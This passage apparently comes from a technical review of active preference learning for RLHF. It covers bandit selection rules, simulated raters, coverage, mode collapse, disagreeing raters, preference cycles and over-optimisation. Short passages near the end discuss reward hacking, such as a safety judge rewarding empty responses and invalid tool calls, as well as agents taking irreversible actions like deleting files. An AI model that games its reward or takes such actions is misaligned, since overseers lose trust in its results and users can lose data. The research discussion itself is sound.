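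Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summarising posts and answering questions. ActiveDPO generally produced higher-scoring responses than random selection, APL and a method that assumes rewards are a weighted sum of features. The scores came from the reward model that had also supplied the labels, and each test used only 100 prompts. In one case the methods finished with similar scores. Lin and colleagues expect smaller differences when the data are very noisy or the model is larger.

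They also found that the most useful comparisons depend on the model being trained. They trained two versions of Gemma-2B on different halves of a dataset, then trained both on each of three sets of comparisons. One set gave the best win rate for the second version and the worst for the first. This supports choosing comparisons during training instead of buying one fixed set for every model.

Oh and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion when they compared APL with random selection in online DPO, using models with up to seven billion parameters. The table gives win rates against the starting model, averaged over three runs, for models trained to avoid harmful answers with two different judges.

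| Judge | Model | Random pairs | APL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Skywork reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork reward model | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork reward model | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |

APL was ahead in only one of the six cases, and by less than a percentage point. Oh and colleagues suggest that the current model's responses are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn well from random pairs.

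APL's one advantage was that it hardly changed Gemma-2B's average score on the standard tests when the safety reward model was the judge. Random selection lowered that score by 9.6 points, though the drop varied greatly between runs because some collapsed.

APL also took much longer than random selection, with one cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model lasting about 181 seconds instead of 9. Even if a cycle produced only one label, the extra time would be about three minutes on one GPU, which may be acceptable if a skilled person has to read two long answers. If another language model supplies the labels cheaply, it could be simpler to buy more of them.

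These results are weaker evidence against Thompson sampling or infomax, because Oh and colleagues tested neither. APL selects pairs with a large estimated gap in reward, regardless of how uncertain that gap is. Lin and colleagues found that it did worse than random selection on Llama-2. They suggest that once the estimates are fairly accurate, APL mostly picks pairs whose winner the model can already predict. DeltaUCB also favors large gaps, but its selection depends on the uncertainty in its estimates too.

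It is also unclear whether careful selection matters less for larger models. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, APL had an advantage at 1 billion parameters but not at 6.9 billion, while Asghari and colleagues found a large benefit from using uncertainty at 9 billion. The two studies used different methods, tasks and judges, so their results don't establish a trend.

### The limits of simulated raters

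Both Google DeepMind simulators use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn rewards into choices, and the learners use the same formula to fit their reward models. The learners may still get the reward function wrong, but they can't be wrong about how rewards lead to choices. The experiments therefore don't test the main assumption of the bandit model. If people's choices don't follow the formula, a learner could become confident in the wrong answer, and these experiments would not detect the error.

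The main rater of Liu and colleagues doesn't choose at random, but its choices still come from a single score for each response, so they can't form a cycle. The choices of GPT-4o-mini and the other language models that served as judges can, because these models compare two responses directly. But they aren't people, and a language model trained on their choices may learn to exploit their particular weaknesses.

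Dwaracherla and colleagues report that in about 75% of held-out comparisons, their simulator gave the higher score to the response that the human rater had chosen. Two simulated choices between the same pair of responses matched about 62% of the time on average. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so by this rough comparison the simulated choices were noisier than the contractors' choices. For C and A in the running example, two raters would agree only 53% of the time.

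The researchers think most of this noise reflects differences between raters, since one person would probably answer the same question the same way twice. Their simulator draws every choice independently, as if a new rater answered each time. In practice, one rater may label hundreds of pairs, and that person's tastes would affect all of them. An ensemble that treats those labels as independent would become too certain too quickly and then explore too little.

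None of these six studies had people judge the pairs that the selection rules chose. Lin and colleagues say they used a reward model to avoid the cost of human labelling in every round. Repeating the main 2024 comparison with human judges would take about 33,000 judgements for a single run, with about 30,000 for passive querying and 3,000 for double Thompson sampling.

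## In what ways are a language model's responses unlike fixed arms?

Human judges would make these experiments more realistic, but a language model's responses would still differ from the levers of a slot machine. A learner that trains a language model cannot see every possible response or choose any of them again at will, as a gambler can with levers, and training keeps changing the responses available to it.

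### Too many responses to try

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^200, or about 10^940, different responses of 200 tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even with only two sensible options for each token, a model could write about 10^60 responses. The learner therefore can't try every arm once, as many bandit algorithms do at the start, and the same long response will almost never appear twice. The prompts may never repeat either. The 200,000 training prompts that Asghari and colleagues used were all different.

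Analyses usually assume that all responses share one reward function, so regret bounds can depend on how complicated that function might be instead of on the number of responses. For infinite sets of functions, Feng and Fu measure this complexity with the bracketing number, the smallest number of narrow bands needed for every function the learner considers to lie inside at least one. For weighted sums of d features, the logarithm of the bracketing number is at most about d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

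These bounds are enormous for a neural network too. A reward model with nine billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, can represent up to N = 2^(1.44 × 10^11) functions, so log N is about 10^11. With η = 1 and a target error of 0.01, Wu and colleagues' formula for a single batch would require about 10^15 comparisons. Asghari and colleagues saw large improvements with fewer than 20,000. Reward models evidently generalise far better than these bounds guarantee, and the bounds don't explain why.

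Part of the explanation may be that many responses are versions of the same answer. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a maths or coding problem and no person judges it. Because exact responses almost never recur, they group responses by how training affects them. A small training step on response j changes the log probability of response i by about

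learning rate × (reward signal for j) × (U_i · U_j)

where U is the gradient of a response's log probability with respect to the model's parameters. If the product U_i · U_j is positive, reinforcing j also reinforces i. Huang and colleagues say that two responses belong to the same strategy if they reinforce each other and react alike to training on other responses.

They tested this on a Qwen model's correct answers to maths problems. Answers that used the same method reinforced each other much more than answers that used different methods. Another language model, asked to list the distinct methods for 1,000 problems, found at least four for each. The number of arms that matter may therefore be closer to four than to 10^940, at least in maths. A person comparing two answers may also care about tone or length, which can differ between answers that use the same method.

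### Responses the model doesn't write

No selection rule can choose a response that isn't among the candidates. If the model writes a certain response once in 10,000 attempts, that response has a 0.16% chance of appearing among 16 candidates and a 1% chance of appearing among 100. A 50% chance requires about 6,900 candidates.

Sampling settings can rule out a response. When Asghari and colleagues generated candidates, they drew each token from the five most likely. This still allows about 10^140 responses of 200 tokens, but any response with a token outside the top five at any step has probability zero. The guarantees for greedy sampling don't cover such a response, because they assume that every response keeps some minimum probability above zero.

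Coverage is the usual name for how well a starting model represents good responses. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures it by the largest value of π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), where π* is the best KL-penalised policy and π_ref is the reference model. A larger value means worse coverage. If the reference model writes C once in 10,000 responses, the best policy at η = 20 writes C about 80% of the time, so the largest ratio is about 8,000.

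Foster and colleagues count the labels a learner needs separately from the responses the model must generate. For online DPO, which collects labels on the model's own responses, both numbers must grow at least as fast as the smaller of the coverage coefficient and exp(η). With XPO's optimistic loss, the number of labels needed does not depend on coverage, but nobody knows how to minimise that loss efficiently, even in simple cases.

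No algorithm can avoid generating a large number of responses unless it asks for almost as many labels as there are possible responses. The proof uses a case with one good response that the starting model rarely writes. The learner can either search blindly through the possible settings of the model or keep sampling until the response turns up. Poor coverage therefore always increases the computing time needed, but not necessarily the number of human labels.

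Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, works in two phases.

1. It draws many pairs of responses from the reference model and asks for feedback only on pairs whose features differ in a way that earlier pairs don't cover. It can screen as many pairs as it likes without increasing the limit on labels.
2. It repeatedly fits a reward function, then asks for feedback on one response from the reference model and another from a policy based on that function. This policy ignores estimated reward differences that the first phase left too uncertain.

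The number of generated responses depends on coverage, though the number of labels doesn't. It remains high after training, because producing one answer from the final policy can take a number of samples proportional to the coverage coefficient. With a coefficient of 8,000 and 200 tokens per response, a single answer could take on the order of 1.6 million tokens. Foster and colleagues prove their results only for a simplified model, equivalent to training just the last layer of a network. In their main analysis the learner sees rewards, though they say the algorithm extends to comparisons.

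Experiments support the importance of coverage. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that rewarded models only for producing a particular quotation. Models that were initially too unlikely to write it, including an unmodified 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model, never learned to.

Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of problems a model can solve. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), trained models beat their base models when each gets only a few attempts at a problem, but the base models often catch up when both get many. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and training raises this to 90% for one problem and lowers it to zero for the other. The average success rate per attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both,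 while the trained model solves only one.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that best-of-N needs good coverage to succeed, but leaves open the minimum coverage that reinforcement learning needs. It also notes that a weaker kind of coverage is enough when only the final answer matters. For example, a model might rarely write any particular proof of a result but often reach the result by some route. Preference training may also need less coverage, because many different responses can be clear or polite.

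The learner can also get candidates from elsewhere, as Melikidze and colleagues did with 30 models. Huang and colleagues instead have another model write short descriptions of several solution methods, then ask the model in training to consider each one. This adds candidates that the model in training might rarely write unprompted, though it must still be able to carry out the method.

### Changing probabilities instead of choosing an arm

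A bandit learner that learns C is best can choose C in the next round, but policy-gradient methods such as PPO shift the model's probabilities only a little at a time.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the simplest version of this process, in which each response i has its own adjustable score z_i and its probability p_i is proportional to exp(z_i). If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, each score changes at the rate

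p_i · (r_i − average reward)

The bracket is called the advantage. The factor p_i is there because the policy must write a response before training can reinforce it.

Suppose again that the policy starts with C at one in 10,000 and splits the rest equally between A and B. C has the largest advantage, 0.55 against 0.05 for A, but A's score initially rises about 450 times as fast because the policy writes A much more often. Without a KL penalty, C's probability falls to about one in 700,000 before it begins to recover. A bandit learner with C among its arms would need far fewer rounds to learn that C is better.

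#### Does training pick one of several good responses?

Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, argue that common training rules can reinforce a response without limit. In their example, a model continues "We had a" with either "wedding" (reward 1) or "party" (reward 0.5). The learner's estimate of the expected reward starts at 0. After each attempt, the learner adds the difference between the reward and the estimate to the score of the word it tried, then sets the estimate to that reward.

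If "wedding" is chosen first, its score rises by 1 and its probability rises from 50% to 73%. The estimate is now 1, so choosing "party" later lowers the score of "party" by 0.5 and resets the estimate to 0.5. The next "wedding" then gains 0.5, and this can go on forever even though both rewards are known. Turner and Einhorn propose subtracting the expected reward of the chosen word instead. The updates stop once the predictions are accurate, with "wedding" at about 62%. Applied to A, B and C from an equal start, this rule would give probabilities of 28%, 25% and 46%, the same as the best KL-penalised policy at η = 1.

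Commenters on the post objected that the fluctuating estimate is not the real cause, and the equation above supports them. Even with the exact average reward as the baseline, "wedding" always has a positive advantage, so its probability approaches 100%. Maximising average reward also requires this. If both words had a reward of 1, the rule that Turner and Einhorn criticise would raise the probability of whichever word it tried first to 73% and then stop, arbitrarily favouring that word without eliminating the other.

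Turner and Einhorn's experiment was also inconclusive. A tiny transformer played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous moves. With PPO, it quickly learned the best strategy. With the modified rule, it kept mixing its moves, but the results varied between runs, and they suspect the model was drifting towards choosing at random.

The probabilities of equally good responses can still diverge when there is also a bad one. For example, a policy might start by writing two good responses, each with a reward of 1, 40% and 20% of the time, and a bad response, with a reward of 0, the other 40%. The two good responses have the same advantage, but the more common one gets larger updates. By the time the bad response is down to 1%, the good ones are at about 88% and 11%. Two independent draws would then give the same response about 79% of the time, making most comparisons useless.

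Sinha and colleagues say that such ratios grow exponentially, but under their own equation this one eventually grows only as the square root of training time. The growth slows because both advantages shrink as the bad response disappears.

Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, although they also say that the equation holds with the penalty as long as the objective is still average reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the best KL-penalised policy keeps equally rewarded responses in the same ratio as the reference model. In the example, the two good responses would stay at two to one. If the reference model produced one of them 99 times as often as the other, the best policy would too.

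A weak penalty also magnifies small differences in reward. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the resulting policy writes A 1.1 times as often as B at η = 1, and about 148 times as often at η = 50. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the reward, the reference model and the penalty together determine the shape of the best policy. They conclude that common settings, including weak penalties and equal rewards, tend to make that policy concentrated.

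A real model may also be unable to represent the best policy exactly. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for a problem with three correct answers. One is correct 93% of the time and gives the three answers in proportions close to the reference model's. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of its responses. Once η exceeds about 16, the second policy has the higher regularised value, because its small gain in accuracy outweighs its large loss of variety.

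Huang and colleagues report that a KL penalty also failed to prevent collapse in their maths experiments. The experiments used GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores a group of responses to the same prompt, and several related methods. Accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. They attribute the drop to training concentrating on one strategy per problem until the model has too few strategies left, though they expect some runs to avoid this.

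Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which would make the policy produce each outcome in proportion to its reward. For A, B and C, this would give 26%, 21% and 53%. But rewards estimated from comparisons have no fixed zero, and adding 10 to all three rewards would make the policy nearly uniform. The method also estimates an outcome's probability from how often it appears in a group of samples. That works for final answers to a maths problem, but almost every long response would appear exactly once.

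### One action or two hundred?

A policy makes 200 choices to write a 200-token response, but the bandit model treats them as a single action. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024) defends this simplification because the reward model scores only the complete response, and the paper's simpler training methods did better than PPO. *From r to Q\** (Rafailov et al., 2024) gives a token-level account of DPO and shows that a model's token probabilities can also represent how promising each partial response is.

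With a KL penalty, both views lead to the same best policy. For a partial response s, define

V(s) = (1/η) · log( average of exp(η·r) over the reference model's completions of s )

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each next token by exp(η × the change in V). Over a whole response, these changes add up to r(y) minus V at the start, which gives the same formula for π* as treating the response as one action.

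Suppose A and B begin with the same token, C begins with a different one, and the reference model writes all three equally often. At η = 2, V is 0.71 at the start, 0.45 after the shared token, and 1.00 after C's first token. The policy should therefore lower the probability of the shared token from 67% to 40% and raise that of C's first token from 33% to 60%. After the shared token, it should choose A 55% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives 22% for A, 18% for B and 60% for C, as before.

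The token-level view shows that the first token was mainly the choice that mattered here, since A and B are almost equally good. Asghari and colleagues instead multiply the gradient of the whole response's log probability by a single number. If a response wins despite one bad sentence, that update reinforces the bad sentence along with the rest. Over many comparisons, responses with the bad sentence should win less often, but the learner may need a lot of data to separate that sentence's effect from the effect of the rest of the response.

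Foster and colleagues note that treating a whole response as one action loses nothing statistically, because adding a token has a completely predictable result. Working token by token can save computation, though. If the best policy makes every token of a 200-token response 10% more likely than the reference model does, the whole response becomes about 190 million times as likely. Under an additional assumption about the best policy, Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose computing time depends on coverage of individual tokens. In this example, the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for each token is only 1.1.

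### Conversations and agent tasks

In a conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's last response. Suppose A asks a clarifying question and C answers immediately. A has a reward of 0.5, and the model can then write a second response with a reward of 0.9, for a total of 1.4. C has a reward of 1.0, but the model has misunderstood what the user wanted, and its second response has a reward of only 0.3, for a total of 1.3. A rater who compares only the first responses will tend to prefer C, and a bandit learner will settle on C however well it explores.

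One could still treat every turn as a separate bandit problem, with the conversation so far as the context. This works if the current response doesn't affect how well later turns can go. Otherwise, the learner needs to predict the future consequences of each response. Asghari and colleagues suggest adding a value model that predicts future rewards, both for conversations and for agents, though their experiments cover only single responses.

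Comparing complete sequences, as Feng and Fu do, avoids the problem in the example. But the rater's single choice then has to provide information about every step in both sequences. Their algorithm also requires the probability of each next state after each action. They assume these probabilities are known, and suggest that in practice the learner could estimate them by counting how often each next state followed each action in the same state. Counting can't work in a free-form conversation, because the same exchange hardly ever happens twice. The learner would need a model of how users respond, which adds another source of error.

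Agents that run commands or edit files can take irreversible actions. In a bandit problem, a bad pull uses up one round and leaves the other arms available. One commenter on Turner and Einhorn's post gives the example of breaking a leg to see what happens, which would rule out many later experiments. Similarly, an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't go back and try something else. Running agents in disposable copies of a computer system makes many such mistakes reversible during training, but this doesn't help when the agent learns from live users.

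### Labels that arrive late

Bandit theory usually lets the learner update its beliefs after every comparison, while preference training collects labels in batches. Over 200,000 comparisons, Asghari and colleagues' online method can incorporate new labels about 3,100 times, their periodic method about eight times, and their offline method once, after all the labels are collected. They note that periodic training improves with shorter periods, but the repeated retraining then takes a lot of computation.

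Batches affect the selection rules differently. In a batch of 64 comparisons for the prompt with responses A, B and C, Infomax would compare B with C all 64 times, because the posterior isn't updated until the batch is complete. Double Thompson sampling would compare A with C about 40 times, A with B 14 times and B with C 10 times, because it makes new random draws for each comparison. Asghari and colleagues prevent exact repeats by using a different prompt for each comparison, but a batch could still contain many comparisons that test the same uncertain feature, such as whether people like bullet points.

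Old comparisons remain accurate if raters' preferences are stable, but they may involve responses that the current model no longer writes. If a reference model that writes C once in 10,000 responses wrote both responses in each of 10,000 comparisons, C would appear in about two of them. The estimate of C's reward, which matters most to the best policy at η = 20, would then depend on those two comparisons. Without the prior, its standard error would be about 1.5, larger than the whole range of rewards from 0 to 1. More labels on the old model's responses would reduce this error very slowly, but a new batch from a policy that had begun to favour C could reduce it quickly.

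## In what ways are human preferences unlike a bandit's feedback?

A slot machine's payouts are noisy, but they are what the gambler wants, and their average approaches the machine's true value over many plays. A rater's choice is only evidence of how much a response benefits the people who use it. More comparisons average out the noise in a win rate, but the win rate can still favour the less beneficial response.

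### Raters who want different things

Suppose a prompt has two new responses, X and Y. For 60% of people, X has a benefit of 0.1 and Y has none. For the other 40%, Y has a benefit of 1.0 and X has none. Averaged over everyone, X is worth 0.06 and Y is worth 0.40, so Y is better by 0.34. But if each rater picks the response that is better for them, X wins 60% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry fit turns this into a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of X.

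The learner therefore settles on X. Its regret against the fitted reward falls to zero, but it still loses 0.34 of average benefit each round, or 340,000 over a million rounds. Better exploration would only make it settle on X sooner.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model can't observe. Here, the hidden context is the group a rater belongs to. In the paper's example, a college admissions chatbot learns from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training removes the information, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it. If the learner could observe each user's group, the group would be part of the context, and the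 learner could show X to the first group and Y to the second, for an average benefit of 0.46.

Noisier raters would help. If every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model on the usual scale, the first group picks X 52.5% of the time and the second group picks it only 26.9% of the time. Y then wins 57.7% of all comparisons, and the fitted gap is 0.31 in Y's favour, close to the true 0.34. People with a lot at stake make fewer mistakes, so how often each group errs reflects how much it cares. X takes the lead only if raters respond to differences in benefit more than about 16 times as strongly as they do on the usual scale.

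Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this effect in general. Each rater in their model follows Bradley–Terry with a personal set of utilities between 0 and 1, and a factor β sets how strongly raters respond to differences. They measure a method by its distortion, the best possible average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves. If each person answers only one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

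(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The unavoidable loss is a factor of only 1.08 at β = 1, where raters are noisy. At β = 10, where they are very consistent, it is a factor of 5, so a method might achieve only a fifth of the possible benefit. When β is large, RLHF without a KL constraint has a worst case of at least about β, twice the unavoidable factor. With the constraint, its worst case can grow exponentially in β.

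Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always show which response has the highest average benefit. They also show that the fit ranks responses correctly if, roughly, people's departures from the average are independent and equally spread out for every response. X and Y violate this condition because people differ much more about Y than about X.

A company might prefer to protect whichever group does worst rather than maximise average benefit. But comparisons don't determine the zero point of each group's rewards, and moving one group's zero can change which group seems worst off. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the only way to combine the groups' rewards that always avoids this problem is a weighted sum plus a constant.

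### What the fitted reward counts

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores, or average win rates, if the learner has unlimited data, samples all pairs equally often and can represent any reward function. With more than two responses, this ranking can differ from the majority's preference.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses D, E, F from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them E, F, D. D beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons. But E always beats F, so E has the highest Borda score, at 0.63 against 0.57 for D, and the fit puts E first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this failure to choose the majority's favourite as a known weakness that RLHF inherits from Borda voting. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the same tendency more favourably, as a preference for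 compromises that no group strongly objects to. E is such a compromise here because no rater ranks it last, while 40% rank D last.

The result also depends on which pairs the learner chooses. If more than half of all comparisons are between D and E, and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs, the fit puts D first instead. A learner that concentrates on the leading candidates, as double Thompson sampling does, could therefore settle on D while one that picks pairs at random settles on E, even if both have unlimited data from the same raters. When Bradley–Terry is correct, the choice of pairs affects only how quickly the learner finds the right ranking. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes the related point that a fitted reward depends on the policy that generated the responses. The ranking can therefore change as training changes the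 policy, even if every rater's preferences stay the same.

Real reward models only approximate Borda voting. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that they learn from a sparse sample of comparisons and have to use one function for all prompts, which obscures the underlying voting rule.

Unlike slot machines, raters can also vote strategically. If the 60% who prefer D pretended to rank F above E, E's Borda score would fall to 0.43 and D would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, though a paid annotator may have little reason to care which response wins.

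One way to detect such disagreement is to have the reward model predict a spread of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with public data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to obtain harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A model that predicted a spread and used the low end as each response's score did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

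The spread for Y would remain even after a billion comparisons, whereas the posterior uncertainty that Thompson sampling uses would shrink. A learner that treated the spread as posterior uncertainty could keep testing Y forever.

### Raters who differ in skill

Some disagreement does come from differences in how careful or knowledgeable raters are. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) models this with a "hidden-utility bandit". In each round, the learner either pulls an arm, whose reward it receives but can't see, or asks one of several teachers, at a cost, to compare two items. As in Jeon and Van Roy's bandit alignment problem, the learner has to decide when a question is worth its cost, but here it also has to decide whom to ask. All the teachers share one reward function, but each has its own cost and its own rationality β, which multiplies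 the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula.

A rater with β = 1 prefers C to A 62% of the time, and one with β = 5 does so 92% of the time. By the two-standard-error rule used earlier, it takes about 63 comparisons from the first rater to tell C from A but only about two from the second, so the second would be worth hiring even at 20 times the price per comparison.

The most reliable teacher isn't always the most useful, though. In the main experiment, a system recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which types of paper are most relevant. The best conference depends on how much more relevant one type is than another. A professor with β = 50 almost always picks the more relevant type, so the system can't learn the size of the gap from the answers. It can learn this from a professor with β = 0.01, but extremely slowly. To tell a gap of 3 from a gap of 1 on the experiment's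 scale, the system would have to distinguish a win rate of 50.75% from one of 50.25%, which takes on the order of 10,000 answers.

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 versions of this problem 25 times each, with 1,000 steps per run. A planner that chose both when to ask and which teacher to ask earned more reward than learners that asked questions only during a fixed initial period. It also did much better than a planner that couldn't choose its teacher.

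Their model deliberately leaves out raters with different values, and applying it to such raters can make the results worse. With X and Y, a learner that assumes a single shared reward function would treat 40% of raters as consistently wrong. The best it could do is assign them a rationality of zero, which removes their influence. X's win rate among the remaining raters would then rise from 60% to 100%, making the learner even more confident in X, although X has the lower average benefit.

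Even if raters share the same values, one number may not describe a rater's skill, because someone who judges code well may judge poetry poorly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the usual model keeps each rater's rationality fixed across all contexts.

The reasons raters disagree matter because Bradley–Terry assumes that disagreement is random error. Freedman and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% to 37% in three well-known RLHF projects. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the disagreements in human-labelled datasets into ten types and traces most of them to factors such as unclear tasks and response style. This suggests that much of the disagreement isn't random. For example, if a prompt doesn't specify how long the answer should be, two careful raters can reasonably choose different responses.

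### Raters who disagree with themselves

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that a single rater's answers average out over time, partly because decades of survey research show that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. They looked for the same problem in two datasets where people had scored similar material more than once on a scale up to 100. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harmfulness, and a reworded version 0.

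Random inconsistency would average out, but in the dataset on harm, annotators' inconsistency was related to their scores. Annotators who were more consistent than average rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

This doesn't show that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing such annotators would produce a better reward model, and they accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. The annotators were also giving scores, and comparing two concrete responses may be easier. Still, the results are a problem for the obvious solution to the X and Y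 case, asking people how much they benefit instead of which response they prefer.

### Preferences that form a cycle

No set of rewards can represent a cycle of preferences, and Munos and colleagues show how a population can have one even if nobody in it does. In their example, three equal groups judge three responses, and each group has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. The first group prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Across the population, the preferred response in each of these pairs wins two-thirds of comparisons.

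With exactly equal groups, all three responses get the same fitted reward. RLHF without a KL penalty always chooses response 1 if the first group shrinks by one percentage point and the others grow by half a point each, and always chooses response 2 if the first group grows instead. The Nash policy, which no other policy can beat on average, still shows each response about a third of the time.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) argues that cycles are almost inevitable among many responses. In the simplest version of its model, three raters each rank the responses at random. Any three responses then have a 1/18 chance of forming a cycle in the majority vote. A hundred responses can be split into 33 separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 85%. But real raters don't rank at random, since they mostly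 agree that gibberish is bad, and a cycle among mediocre responses does little harm if one response beats them all.

There is little direct evidence of cycles in human raters' preferences. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. In sets of three models where the first beat the second and the second beat the third, a Bradley–Terry ranking kept that order in 77% of cases. The other 23% may include true cycles, but close matches with few votes would produce the same result. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested its method on artificial cyclic preferences, created by switching criteria, for example judging one pair by honesty and the next by helpfulness. The test shows that a model can learn cycles, but it doesn't show that people's overall choices contain them.

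A general preference model handles cycles by taking two responses as input and predicting which one wins. Munos and colleagues then train a policy towards the Nash equilibrium, using the predicted win rate against an opponent as the reward. IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, also works with preferences directly, but Munos and colleagues note that it optimises against a fixed opponent. Using a fixed opponent is simpler, but in a cycle the best response depends on which opponent is used.

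These methods have several drawbacks. A reward model needs 100 evaluations to rank 100 candidates, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. The solution may be a mixture, in which case users with the same prompt get different answers by design. Training against a moving opponent can also be unstable. Munos and colleagues use a blend of the current and initial policies as the opponent, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) steadies training by also keeping the policy close to an earlier version of itself.

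A model that allows cycles also has more parameters to estimate. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) let every feature of one response interact with every feature of the other. With 1,000 features, such a model can have up to 499,500 separate parameters, compared with 1,000 for a linear reward. The paper's regret bound for greedy sampling is proportional to η·d⁴·(log T)², where d is the number of features. This avoids the exponential dependence on η in earlier greedy bounds, but the bound requires the available responses to be varied enough. It also grows quickly with the number of features, since d⁴ is already 10,000 for ten features.

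Nash learning has an advantage even without cycles. Gölz and colleagues prove that its worst-case distortion is about β/2, the lowest possible, with or without a KL constraint. But if X and Y are the only options and raters never make mistakes, Nash learning still picks X every time, because X wins 60% of comparisons. The guarantee gives little protection here because it weakens as raters become more consistent.

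### Optimising an estimate too hard

A learner can also go wrong when raters agree, because it optimises an estimate of what they like. Suppose it chooses the highest-scoring of eleven responses. Ten are ordinary, each with a true reward of 0.5 and an estimate that is typically off by 0.1. The other is strange, with a true reward of 0 and an estimate that is typically off by 0.5. If the errors are independent and normal, the learner picks the strange response about 10% of the time. With ten times as many responses of each kind, it picks a strange one about half the time, and with a hundred times as many, about 99% of the time. The average true reward falls from 0.45 to 0.25 and then almost to zero, while the winning estimate keeps rising, because searching more responses turns up larger errors.

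Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. A large reward model stood in for people and labelled comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised a policy against a smaller model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, they found that the true score roughly followed

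d · (a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty acted much like stopping early and didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the start.

Two examples of over-optimisation from 2026 are the empty responses that Oh and colleagues' safety judge rewarded and the invalid tool calls of Cursor's Composer. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that a chi-squared penalty can reduce over-optimisation. If the policy writes a response 100 times as often as the reference model does, the KL penalty is proportional to log 100, or about 4.6, while the chi-squared penalty is proportional to 99. The chi-squared penalty therefore discourages a policy much more strongly from relying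 on a few responses that the reference model rarely writes.

Thompson sampling helps with some of these errors. It tends to select a response that a posterior draw overrates, and a rater then compares that response with another. If the response is worthless, it will lose most of its comparisons with ordinary ones, and the posterior will correct the estimate. A learner that optimises against a fixed reward model gets no such correction. The benefit depends on collecting new labels as the policy changes, and on the posterior being wide where the reward model is wrong. If every member of an ensemble overrates the same response, Thompson sampling won't treat that response as especially uncertain. Once labelling stops, further optimisation can find errors that nobody has tested.

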